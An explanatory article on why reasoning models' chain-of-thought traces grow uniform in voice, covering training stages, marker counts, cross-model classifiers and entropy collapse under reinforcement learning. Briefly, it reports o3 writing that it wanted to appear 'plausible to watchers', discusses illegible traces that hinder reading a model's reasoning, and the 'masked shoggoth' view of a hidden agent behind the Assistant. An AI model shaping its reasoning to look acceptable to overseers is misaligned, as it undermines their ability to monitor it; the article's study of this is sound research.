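# Why reasoning models come to think in a uniform voice, and what that says about their character

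## What is a reasoning model's voice, and what would it mean for it to converge?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called its reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. According to Nathan Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, the first successful products of the training that makes this habit strong were OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, and R1, which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released in January 2025. The rest of the industry soon followed. In May 2026 an OpenAI reasoning model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one attempt. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) discusses this result alongside the continuing puzzle of what such models are doing when they reason.

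Traces differ in manner as well as in content. Suppose pens cost £2 for three, and the question is what 18 pens cost. One model might write:

> The pens come in packs of three, and each pack costs £2. Dividing 18 by 3 gives 6 packs. Six packs at £2 each cost £12. The answer is therefore £12.

Another might write:

> 18 pens, 3 for £2. 18 × 2 = 36. Wait, that's per pack, not per pen. 18/3 = 6 packs. 6 × 2 = 12. Hmm, check: 12/18 ≈ 0.67 each, times 3 is 2. Good. £12.

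Both are invented, but the second is close to what real models produce. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, quote the open model Olmo 3 writing "Wait, is that correct?" before it rechecks a step. After further training, the model wrote "Wait, 2 is 2/1." in a solution that used "wait" 36 times.

The voice of a trace is this recurring surface. *Style over Substance* (2025) uses "style" to mean mainly a trace's length, its wording and how often it returns to earlier steps, as distinct from whether the model has understood the problem. The easiest part to measure is the marker, a short recurring word or phrase that opens a check or a change of approach, such as "wait" in the second trace above. Researchers usually count markers per thousand tokens. Tokens are the pieces in which a model reads and writes text, such as common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation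 marks. "Wait," with its comma is typically two tokens.

A trace is ordinary text, as the programmer Armin Ronacher explains in *What Is Reasoning* (2026), so nothing in the medium forces this manner on a model. His example is gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models. The model emits a special token that opens a channel named "analysis", writes its working there, then opens a channel named "final" for the answer. Software outside the model separates the two streams. The amount of thinking also depends on plain text, a line such as "Reasoning: low" in the instructions. With thinking switched off, some older models have written their reasoning into a command-line tool and discarded the output. Companies with closed models usually hide the raw trace, so most of the detailed evidence about voice comes from models whose weights are public.

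### How a reasoning model is made

A model acquires its habits over several stages of training, which differ in whose reasoning the model sees. Olmo 3 is the best case to follow because the Allen Institute for AI published the data and intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the model) along with the final model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole sequence.

Training starts with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token in text. The smaller Olmo 3 was pretrained on 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages and other documents written by people. Pretraining adjusts the model's policy, the rule that gives each possible next token a probability. After "18 × 2 = 36." in the pen problem, a policy might give 30% to "Wait", 50% to "So", and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. Every later stage changes the same probabilities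 by different means.

Mid-training keeps the next-token objective but uses a much smaller, selected mix of data, which was 100 billion tokens for Olmo 3. Many reasoning traces enter the training data at this stage. The Olmo team had two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, write traces for tasks that exercise particular abilities, such as backtracking and self-evaluation, and added existing collections of synthetic traces. In a trial on an intermediate version of the mix, including traces and instruction data raised the team's mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7, before any later training. Other developers rely on this stage even more. According to *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), reasoning material made up 64% of the mid-training data for Solar Open, a model trained largely on Korean and English, and about half of that material was synthetic. The rationale, according to *Primitives and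 Paths* (2026), is that mid-training can supply the elementary skills that reinforcement learning will later combine and amplify.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents and has no settled habit of answering questions. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate example responses. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think learned from about 2.3 million of them, with reasoning traces largely from two earlier models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1. The team filtered out examples with incomplete reasoning, wrong answers, mentions of other developers or excessive repetition. These filters would not catch the earlier models' ordinary verbal habits, so Olmo presumably learned those too.

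Next, preference tuning trains the model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, making it more likely to respond like the better one. For Olmo 3, the better response in each pair came from a strong version of Alibaba's Qwen 3 and the worse one from a very weak version. The team had found that further imitation of the strong model's traces made Olmo 3 worse, but that training on the contrast between good and bad responses still helped.

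Up to this point, every trace in the training data has come from somewhere else. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains the model on its own attempts. In Lambert's example, the model has to find the sum of all primes below 20. A small program pulls the last boxed number from the model's solution and gives a reward of 1 if that number is 77 and 0 otherwise, so the wording of the solution has no effect on the score. Training samples several answers to each question, adjusts the model towards the correct ones, and returns to the same questions, sometimes hundreds or thousands of times. Olmo 3 Think used about 105,000 prompts. A fifth of them were general chat, where answers were not strictly verifiable and another language model gave them a score between 0 and 1.

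The arithmetic of the update matters for style. Olmo 3's method compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same prompt:

A = r − (average r in the group)

Here r is the attempt's reward and A is its advantage, which sets how strongly training pushes the attempt's probability up or down. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success gets an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. The same advantage applies to every token in the attempt, so everything in a successful attempt becomes a little more likely, whether or not it helped (1a3orn, 2025, *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*).

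Some experiments skip the imitation stages and apply reinforcement learning directly to a base model, which is known as zero-RL. The Allen Institute released one such model, Olmo 3 RL-Zero. The "zero" can mislead, because the base model had already been trained on many traces from other models during mid-training.

### Speaker, situation and character

A single model can write in very different ways within one reply. In an example Lambert prints, R1 was asked for a short poem about a goldfish. It began its trace "Okay, the user wants a short poem about a goldfish", then delivered a poem that opens "A gilded bowl, a crystal globe". The trace and the poem are in different registers, which are ways of using language that go with a situation rather than a particular speaker. For example, a doctor and a plumber both leave out words like "the" and "a" when they take notes.

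An idiolect, by contrast, is the habitual wording of one speaker, or here of one model. 1a3orn's candidate comes from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, which wrote in a trace that it wanted to appear "plausible to watchers", apparently meaning people who might read the trace. Some commenters on the post thought the ordinary or religious sense of "watchers" explained the wording well enough. Either way, one occurrence cannot show that the wording is habitual.

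A persona is a character, with traits and aims, that a model can enact. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic give the example of a base model continuing a story about David, whose ex-colleague wants a reference for a job David also wants. To continue the story well, the model has to represent what David wants and how far he will go to get it. Marks and colleagues argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many such characters, and that later training selects and refines one, the Assistant, whom users normally meet.

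These distinctions matter because a character can change how it writes without changing its aims, and two characters with opposed aims can both write terse notes full of "wait".

### Four things that "convergence" can mean

People who say a model's voice has converged may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

Convergence may mean that a model sounds the same on every problem. We can test this by comparing its traces on unlike tasks, such as an integral, a bug and a poem. R1's goldfish trace hints at this kind of convergence. After collecting images of bowls and sunlight, the model writes "Let me check the rhythm and flow", the same move a model makes in a mathematical trace before re-adding a column. A single trace proves little, but a high rate of such self-checks on tasks with nothing to calculate would be some evidence of convergence.

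It may instead be that repeated samples resemble each other, so that the same prompt, run fifty times, yields nearly the same text. Here the useful quantity is entropy, which measures how spread out a model's choices are:

H = −Σ p ln p

The sum runs over the options, and p is the probability of each. If four openings are equally likely, H is 1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, H is 0.17. Raising e to the power H gives the effective number of options, which is 4 in the first case and about 1.2 in the second. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, and a river appeared in 80.5% of them. Among the responses that used a single metaphor, the effective number of images was 1.86.

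In a third sense of the word, a style converges over training when later checkpoints differ less and less from one another. Testing this requires access to the checkpoints, which is why Olmo 3 is often used in this literature. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 responses per prompt from 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints on 15 tasks and measured how far apart the responses were in meaning. In the Think line, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's diversity, preference tuning removed another 4 points, and reinforcement learning restored 4. The RL-Zero models kept 93% on average. Most of the loss in the Think line therefore came while the model was imitating two teachers, which doesn't fit well with the common assumption that reinforcement learning causes the narrowing.

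However, Karouzos and colleagues removed the traces and compared only final answers, so their results don't directly measure the voice of the reasoning. Variety of wording and variety of meaning can also move in opposite directions. In their creative writing results, the Think model's score for lexical variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Uniform traces could show the reverse, with the same "wait" and "hmm" appearing in different routes to a solution.

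Finally, models from different laboratories may grow alike. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from repetition within one model and reports both. The study gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and measured how similar the answers were using sentence embeddings, which represent meaning as numbers. Within a single model, average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" for the same product description.

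Schaeffer and colleagues object that these figures lack a proper baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared them with answers to unrelated prompts, which naturally score near zero. When Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs still scored above 0.8. The original same-prompt pairs passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remained, but nobody had collected human answers for comparison. The objection applies more strongly to reasoning traces than to metaphors. Any two correct solutions to the pen problem will contain 18, 3, 6 and 12 in much the same order, so a similarity score means little until the shared content is subtracted.

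Models from different laboratories can also sound alike because they learned from the same model. A model trained to imitate R1's reasoning traces starts out sounding like R1, and models that share a teacher will share mannerisms they didn't develop independently.

### The main question

None of these four kinds of sameness shows whether the voice in the trace belongs to a single agent with its own aims. It would if training had unified the model into one policy behind everything it writes. But the voice may be only a style of reasoning that quite different characters can share.

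Formally, every model has exactly one policy, because one network assigns all the probabilities, including those for David's next line and for the Assistant's. The dispute is over whether that network behaves as one agent across all its roles. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on a closely related question. At one end is the "masked shoggoth", an alien agent that plays the Assistant for reasons of its own. At the other, the network resembles an operating system that runs the characters but has no aims of its own, and any aims belong to the characters.

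Reasoning traces don't fit neatly into this picture. Marks and colleagues think it is unclear whether models treat the chain of thought as the Assistant's own thinking or as a computation that merely helps produce the Assistant's behaviour. If models treat it as such a computation, the word "wait" in a trace need not be in anyone's voice, even the Assistant's.

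## How alike do reasoning traces sound, within one model and across laboratories?

Reasoning models from different laboratories go through much the same steps in their traces. They restate the problem, try an approach, question it and check their work. But their wording differs enough that a simple program can usually tell which model wrote a trace.

### Three manners of thinking aloud

R1's chatty manner also appears in models trained on its traces. One small model of this kind, working on a binomial expansion, starts "Okay, so I need to find", continues "Hmm, alright, let me think", and near the end writes "Wait, just to make sure". *Understanding Aha Moments* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives this example and compares four such models with four ordinary chat models of the same families and sizes. DeepSeek uses "aha moment" for the point where a model reconsiders its work in a human-sounding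 tone. Yang and colleagues gave both groups logic and number puzzles, 100 at each level of difficulty, and counted the words that opened each sentence. The ordinary models favoured "Combining", "According", "Determine" and "First". The R1-type models favoured "Wait", "Alright", "Hmm" and "Okay", and they wrote "I" where the ordinary models tended to write "we".

Yang and colleagues take the "I" as a sign of greater self-awareness. But all four R1-type models learned from the same teacher, which explains their shared "I" at least as well. (Whether R1 itself developed "wait" or inherited it is a separate question.) The pronoun also seems to depend on the context. In the binomial example, when the same small model moves from its trace to its answer, it writes "we use the binomial theorem", as a textbook would.

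OpenAI's models write something closer to notes. The open-weight gpt-oss, working on small divisibility puzzles, produces lines such as "2 divides product: yes" and "So product divisible by 2", and Ronacher remarks that GPT reasoning text "sounds really funny". The closed models write even more tersely. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) prints a GPT-5 trace that contains "Need ensure no topic. Internally process." The older o3 also used ordinary words in odd senses, for reasons still in dispute. The most compressed traces so far come from GPT-6 Astra. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compares them with those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on the same problems. Asked to show that three numbers add up to 3, Astra subtracted one equation from another, factored the result without writing out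 the steps and ended "so sum3". Other models can struggle with this shorthand. When Luo and colleagues gave Astra's traces to weaker models, those models sometimes failed to give an answer that was already in the trace.

Claude's prose is fuller. On the same algebra, Opus 4.8 wrote out the subtraction, expansion and factoring line by line. To check a division, it split the product into two parts, added them and wrote "Yes. Good.", where Astra put only a few symbols between "verify" and "yes". But on problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics contest, Panfilov and colleagues found Opus 4.8 terse too. One trace opens with "This is a known AIME problem" and gives the answer on the next line, before any verification. In nine of the 18 Opus traces they inspected, the model stated the answer before deriving it. On a larger set of 90 contest problems, the median trace was 1,100 tokens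 for Opus and 1,700 for Sol, while the medians for six open-weight models ranged from 5,700 to 25,400.

The evidence about closed models is thin, so these descriptions are tentative. Anthropic showed users nearly all of Claude's raw reasoning in 2025, up to Sonnet 4.5. By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all hid the raw text, and users of Claude and GPT saw at most a summary. According to Panfilov and colleagues, a displayed summary is about a fifth as long as the reasoning behind it. It is also a poor guide to voice, because a different and usually cheaper model writes it. In one case the summary replaced "Let me verify by computing" with "Let me set up coordinates", which turned a check into a fresh derivation. Panfilov and colleagues could compare only 33 traces with their summaries, and all 33 were reconstructions that may contain copying errors. Luo and colleagues used substitutes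 for the hidden text. They tested the substitutes on two open models whose real traces are visible, and found similar wording and nearly equal scores.

### Measuring a voice

The simplest measure is the rate of markers per 1,000 tokens. A trace of 2,400 tokens with 18 uses of "wait" and 6 of "hmm" has a rate of 10. A raw count would mislead, since some models write twenty times as much as others on the same problem. The rate can also mislead. Two models may split the same text into different numbers of tokens, so a fair comparison runs every trace through one tokeniser. Ordinary uses of "wait", as in a problem about people who wait for a bus, inflate the rate. A single figure per trace also hides changes within it. DeepSeek V3.2 tends to begin in near-complete sentences and end in clipped notes, gradually dropping "is" and "are".

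Rates do not show the mix of markers, and two models with the same rate can still have different habits. Jensen-Shannon divergence compares mixes. Suppose model A opens 60% of its checks and changes of approach with "wait", 30% with "hmm" and 10% with "alternatively", while model B's shares are 20%, 30% and 50%. The method first averages the two:

| Opener | Model A (p) | Model B (q) | Average (m) |
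|---|---|---|---|
| wait | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| hmm | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| alternatively | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

It then measures how far each model lies from the average and takes the mean of the two distances:

JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

For A, the sum is 0.6 × log₂(1.5) + 0 + 0.1 × log₂(⅓), or 0.351 − 0.158, about 0.19. For B, it is 0.2 × log₂(0.5) + 0 + 0.5 × log₂(1.67), or −0.200 + 0.368, about 0.17. The mean of the two is 0.18 bits, on a scale from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for models with no opener in common.

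If a trace is equally likely to come from A or B, identifying its source takes one bit of information, and a single opener provides 0.18 bits on average. An "alternatively" favours B by 5 to 1, a "wait" favours A by 3 to 1, and a "hmm" favours neither. If the openers are independent, the odds multiply, so four "waits" and one "alternatively" favour A by 81 to 5, or about 16 to 1. Long traces contain dozens of openers, so two models that sound much the same to a human reader can be told apart almost perfectly. Accurate identification is therefore rather weak evidence that the voices are far apart.

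Small samples add noise, and even two halves of one model's output will diverge somewhat. The divergence between those halves is the baseline for judging a difference between models.

Luo and colleagues used a cruder measure that needs no word list. They compressed the traces with ordinary file compression, which shrinks text a lot when it is full of stock phrases. Astra's traces shrank least on all three benchmarks, in mathematics, science and programming.

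### One model on many kinds of problem

R1 is the best-studied case, because its traces are open. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) found that these traces follow a fixed order. R1 defines the problem, breaks it down to reach an interim answer, reconsiders how it set up the problem several times, often with "wait" or "alternatively", and then settles on a final answer. The first few times it reconsiders, it sometimes tries something new, but later it mostly repeats earlier reasoning, which Marjanović and colleagues call rumination.

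R1 reasons this way even on tasks that hardly call for it. When Marjanović and colleagues asked it for pictures made of text characters, it relied on symbolic and mathematical reasoning. They also gave it sentences that people find hard to parse, along with easy ones for comparison, and it repeated itself over the easy ones too. R1's reasoning did vary with language on moral questions, where it was much longer in English than in Chinese.

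Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, saw a similar carry-over in Seed-Coder, a model whose reasoning training used only programming data. On 20% of a set of mathematics problems, it wrote a Python function and simulated running it. Qwen3-8B did anything code-like on only 2%, and only where the problem contained drawing code. They also asked models to begin their reasoning on graduate-level science questions with the sentence "I am a large language model." None of the open models did so reliably, and the Qwen3 models often put the sentence at the start of the answer instead. At least in these models, the user has less control over the trace than over the reply.

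A model's reasoning strategy is more flexible than its manner. In *The CoT Encyclopedia*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) labelled the strategies of three open reasoning models on science, general-knowledge and mathematics questions, for example whether a trace worked top-down or bottom-up. The more similar two questions were, the more similar the strategies, and this accounted for about 40% of the variation. They then trained models with reinforcement learning on data that differed in subject or in format. Changing the subject had an effect below 0.2 (Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread), while changing the format from multiple choice to free-form had effects of up to 1.5. Models trained on multiple choice wrote short, structured traces that surveyed the options, and models trained on free-form questions wrote long, sequential ones with frequent checks. The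 subject seems to have little effect on a model's manner, which may partly explain why a manner learned on mathematics turns up elsewhere.

So an R1-type model largely sounds the same from task to task, though the evidence comes mostly from questions with checkable answers. None of these studies compares marker rates across different kinds of tasks.

### Many attempts at one problem

One group of interpretability researchers collected 1,000 traces from one model on one prompt and tried to map them. They did this for several prompts, nearly all short puzzles given to gpt-oss-20b. They cut each trace into pieces that held a single idea, then merged pieces that meant the same thing, using sentence embeddings and, for borderline cases, a language model. For example, "2 divides product: yes" and "That's divisible by 2 obviously" became one step. The average trace, 316 tokens long, became a path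 through about 33 steps, and the map was one thirty-fifth the size of the original text.

That is a lot of repetition, though some of it comes from the puzzle's own numbers. The routes varied much more than the wording. The maps were tangles with no obvious structure, and on a puzzle about sisters some paths led to the right answer, 10, and others to a common wrong one, 7. The researchers also tried to predict from part of a trace how often the model would go on to answer correctly. The map did better than methods without the merging step, but still not very well.

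Panfilov and colleagues found that in some models the wording of a trace depends on its first few words. They made six open-weight models begin their traces with four words taken from Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol and then continue freely. They removed those four words and trained a classifier to tell the resulting traces from the model's usual ones. They measured the classifier by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random trace from one set above a random trace from the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. The AUC was 0.97 for GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, after a Sol opening, and 0.93 for Kimi-K3, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, after an Opus opening. Four words from one of the model's own earlier traces made almost no difference (0.51 to 0.54), and DeepSeek-V3.1's traces changed little with either an Opus or a Sol opening (0.56 to 0.58).

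GLM-5.2's traces also became shorter, with the median falling from 17,600 tokens to 7,800 when they opened with four words from Opus. Those four words cannot contain an instruction to be brief, so the model must already have been able to reason more briefly, and the opening brought this out. Repeated samples from GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3 may therefore sound alike partly because they nearly always start alike.

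### Successive versions of a model

Karouzos and colleagues compared only Olmo 3's final answers, so their results do not show whether the voice of its traces settled during training. Successive releases of a model give weak evidence that the voice does not settle. Using the same kind of classifier, Panfilov and colleagues compared two later Kimi models with Kimi-K2.5. Kimi-K2.6 was still fairly close to Kimi-K2.5, with a score of 0.94, but Kimi-K3 was completely separable from it, with a score of 1.00. Moonshot may have changed many things between those releases, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

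### Models from different laboratories

The models make very similar reasoning moves. Lee and colleagues looked for verification, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal in three open models: QwQ-32B, s1.1-32B and one distilled from R1. The differences were tiny, with a Cohen's d of about 0.1. They reached 0.4, still modest, on finer criteria that a language model had drawn from the traces. QwQ and the R1-derived model both build on Alibaba's Qwen, which would make them more alike, but Luo and colleagues found much the same among closed models. They sorted steps into seven types, such as planning, exploring and verifying, and concluded that the models differ mainly in how much they write and much less in which operations they perform. Astra also branched less and went more directly to its answer.

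Reasoning traces from different models are easy to tell apart by their words and habits. Chen and colleagues built a method that finds the distinguishing features without a preset list. A language model reads two traces on the same question from different models and describes in plain words how they differ. It then marks those features in other traces, and a simple statistical classifier learns to predict from the marks which model wrote each trace. Each time the classifier fails, the language model proposes more features. Across 24,444 traces from 12 open models, the method picked the right one of two models 80% to 100% of the time when they differed substantially in size, family or speciality. It did worse on models built on the same base. One feature it found was that Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus repeatedly checks that its answer is in the required format.

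On the hardest science and mathematics questions, Chen and colleagues' classifier needed data on how often each habit appeared in a trace, not just whether it appeared. The models seemed to share the same habits but use them in different proportions, like the two invented models with their three openers.

Panfilov and colleagues (2026) report sharper results. Their classifier used only runs of three to five characters, ignored length, and was tested on problems that were not in its training data. It scored at least 0.96 when comparing any of the six open models, writing normally, with Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and between 0.45 and 0.53 when comparing two halves of a single model's output. They also listed each model's forty most characteristic words and phrases. Most pairs of lists had almost nothing in common, but Kimi-K3's and Sol's shared 12 of their 68 distinct entries, many of them hedges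 such as "perhaps" and "likely". GLM-5.2, which comes from a different laboratory, was about as close to Kimi-K2.5 (0.95) as Kimi-K2.6 was (0.94).

Panfilov and colleagues say their tests cannot establish whether one model learned from another's output, as such resemblances might suggest. They had few problems to work with and could not control how outside companies ran the open models.

The broadest comparison is an informal one by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who has read a great many raw traces. Nostalgebraist finds that the traces of OpenAI's o3, and to some extent those of OpenAI's other models, are uniquely hard to read, while those of Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and several smaller families stay much closer to ordinary English. Some of the more readable models are more capable than o3 or probably had more reinforcement learning, so nostalgebraist doubts that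 ability or training time explains the gap.

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* is the main evidence on the other side. In its test of 14 models, R1, QwQ and R1-Zero (a sibling of R1 trained by reinforcement learning directly on the base model) often produced passages of nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters before returning to coherent answers. Claude models were more legible. nostalgebraist replies that R1's traces are nearly always readable in practice, and suggests giving R1, QwQ and o3 the same hard science question to see the difference. 1a3orn read hundreds of traces from DeepSeek and other Chinese models and also found none that were naturally unintelligible. Some sceptics blamed the garbled R1 passages on the companies hosting the model, though a critic in the same exchange says the paper's author has since answered that objection.

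The two sides may be describing different things, since a model can write readable English most of the time and still break down in long traces. Later evidence supports nostalgebraist's narrower claim about OpenAI. Panfilov and colleagues also found hard-to-read reasoning more common in GPT models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, than in Claude or Gemini. But "close to ordinary English" is a loose grouping. It includes GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Opus 4.8, though the first two write traces 10 or 20 times as long as Opus 4.8's.

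## Why would reinforcement learning narrow a style that the reward does not grade?

The check on a mathematics answer ignores wording, so it does not penalize a model for writing its trace in one style rather than another. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) proves that when the reward depends only on the outcome, the language of a trace can move arbitrarily far from human language without lowering the expected reward. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) Supervised fine-tuning does limit this drift, because it ties the model to a fixed body of example text. But the theorem only concerns what training permits, and a model free to write in any style could keep writing in many. The tendency to narrow comes from how training applies a reward for the whole attempt to the individual words.

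### From one reward to thousands of tokens

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside the network, in the direction that raises the average reward. The policy-gradient rule gives that direction:

∇J = E[ A · Σ ∇ log π(yₜ | hₜ) ]

J is the average reward, yₜ is the token the model wrote at position t, and hₜ is everything before it. π(yₜ | hₜ) is the probability the policy gave that token, and ∇ log π is the direction to change the parameters to make the token more likely. The sum runs over every token in the attempt, A is the attempt's advantage, and E is an average over many attempts. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applies the same rule, with the plain reward in place of A, to training on random rewards. The update can still be computed there because it does not depend on why an attempt succeeded.

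At one point in the earlier pen problem, the policy gives 30% to "Wait", 50% to "So" and 20% to everything else, treated here as one option. The network computes a score for each option, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. If the model writes "Wait" and the attempt succeeds with an advantage of 0.75, the rule raises the logit of "Wait" by 0.75 × (1 − 0.3) and lowers each of the others by 0.75 times its own probability, all multiplied by a learning rate. With a learning rate of 1, far larger than any real one, "Wait" rises from 30% to 50% and "So" falls from 50% to 34%. The update is the same whether the check after "Wait" caught a mistake or merely repeated a correct sum.

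Failed attempts push the other way. If all eight attempts at a problem contain "Wait" at the same point and two succeed, the two pushes of +0.75 and the six of −0.25 add up to zero. So on average a habit gains nothing if it is equally common in successes and failures. It gains when it is more common in successes, which can happen because the habit helps, because it tends to accompany something else that helps, or by chance in a particular sample.

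### A marker with a small advantage

How much does a small correlation with success matter? One case has an exact answer. Developers sometimes add a penalty for moving away from the model's starting policy, π₀. They measure the distance with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL:

KL = Σ π ln(π / π₀)

Training then maximises the average reward minus β times the KL, so a larger β keeps the model closer to where it began. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof that the best policy for this objective is the old one, tilted by the reward:

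new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose a marker opens 10% of a model's checks, and attempts that contain it succeed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for attempts without it. If we treat the choice of opener as a single decision whose reward is the average success rate that follows, the marker's 0.1 advantage in reward multiplies its weight relative to the alternatives by e^(0.1/β). With β = 0.1, that factor is about 2.7, and the marker's share rises from 10% to about 23%. With β = 0.02, the factor is about 148, and the share rises to about 94%.

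The penalty explains the difference. Using the marker every time would raise the overall success rate from 51% to 60%, a gain of 0.09. The KL of that policy is ln 10, or about 2.3, so the penalty is 0.23 at β = 0.1, which exceeds the gain, but only 0.046 at β = 0.02, which does not. At the lower β, the ten-point advantage is therefore enough to make the policy use the marker almost every time, even though nobody chose to reward that word.

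A marker that starts with zero probability stays at zero, because the formula only multiplies the starting probability. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) makes the same point through the penalty, which becomes infinite for any policy that gives probability to something the starting policy gave none. Real networks rarely give anything a probability of exactly zero, but a marker that began at one in a billion, with the same advantage, would reach only about one in seven million at β = 0.02. The model would almost never write it, and training cannot reinforce a word that never appears in an attempt.

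The example's result depends on holding the success rates fixed at 60% and 50%, because a model about to write "wait" cannot yet know whether the attempt will succeed. If the formula applies to complete traces instead, each with a reward of 1 or 0, nearly all the probability moves to correct traces. Of the original attempts, 6% were correct with the marker and 45% were correct without it, so the marker's share rises only from 10% to 12% (6 out of 51), and the style hardly narrows.

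That second outcome is the starting model with its mistakes removed. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training tends not to reach it, because a network that writes one token at a time often cannot represent such a policy. When β is small, the reward for being right outweighs the penalty for losing variety, and the model can become reliably right by limiting itself to fewer and fewer correct outputs. The argument is qualitative and doesn't predict which outputs survive, but it suggests that a real training run should end somewhere between the two calculated outcomes, and nearer the uniform one when the penalty is weak.

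### Entropy collapse

Many runs set β to zero, so only the size and number of updates limit how far the policy moves. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models on mathematics and programming problems without the penalty. The models came from four families and had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In all of them, the average entropy per token dropped sharply at the start and kept falling towards zero, a pattern known as entropy collapse. In runs of 2,400 steps, the first 200 steps accounted for 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy.

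Cui and colleagues derive the drop from the policy-gradient rule. For a small update,

change in entropy ≈ −η · Cov(log π, π · A)

where η is the learning rate and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Entropy falls when the tokens that were already likely also have high advantages, and it rises when success comes from unlikely ones. Since the models in these runs were usually right to be confident, the covariance stayed positive and the entropy kept falling.

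Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, separated the effect of successes from that of failures. They trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model only on tokens with positive or zero advantage, and another only on tokens with negative or zero advantage. The first ended with an entropy of 0.015 and the second with 0.88. This is because a model samples its likely tokens most often, so a success makes those tokens even more likely, while a failure moves probability back towards the alternatives. The two copies had almost the same average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, at 42.3% and 42.7%.

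That result sits awkwardly with a striking claim by Cui and colleagues, who found that accuracy in their runs followed a simple curve:

R = −a · exp(H) + b

Cui and colleagues fitted a curve relating accuracy to entropy, with two constants for each model and dataset. Using only the first 36 training steps, they predicted the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models over the next 200 to within about one percentage point. The curve suggests that a model gains accuracy by losing variety, and stops improving when the variety runs out. Cui and colleagues warned that the curve might not be universal, since other researchers had seen different patterns, and Jin and colleagues found a clear exception. They added a bonus for entropy that applied only when entropy fell below its level before training. Accuracy on a contest benchmark kept rising, and ended higher than in a run whose entropy had collapsed.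 So a model can learn to solve harder problems without becoming so uniform.

Preventing entropy collapse is difficult. When Cui and colleagues tried a constant entropy bonus, small bonuses had little effect, a large one made the entropy explode, and one in between kept it stable but didn't improve accuracy. A KL penalty also kept the entropy stable but made the model worse. Restraining only the tokens with high covariance worked better. In one model, the 0.02% of tokens with the highest covariance averaged 5.65, compared with 0.003 across all tokens. Leaving a few such tokens out of the update, a method called Clip-Cov, raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average score from 45.8 to 50.3, and penalising changes to them raised it to 52.2. *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Bunch* (2026) also traces the collapse to a small number of decision points, where the model is overconfident, and reports that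 restraining about 5% of tokens is enough to keep the reasoning diverse. The choice between writing "wait" and carrying on is plausibly one of those points.

*SCOPE-RL* (2025) finds that raising entropy improves performance as a model escapes collapse, but worsens it beyond some optimum. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of failed and successful runs, reports that Clip-Cov slowed some collapses but did not fix them, and that in other runs low entropy was useful sharpening. In a run described in *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025), words such as "wait" and "perhaps" were common early on but gave way to stock openers such as "so" and "let" by steps 80 to 200. Narrowing can evidently make the familiar markers rarer as well as more common. The next section covers how their rates change in larger runs.

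### What disappears when entropy falls

Entropy does not distinguish variety that matters from variety that does not. Suppose a model has two ways to solve a problem and four ways to word each, all equally likely. Its entropy over complete traces is ln 8, or 2.08, of which 0.69 comes from the choice of method and 1.39 from the wording. If training harmlessly fixes the wording and keeps both methods, the entropy falls to 0.69. If it eliminates one method and keeps the four wordings of the other, the entropy falls only to 1.39.

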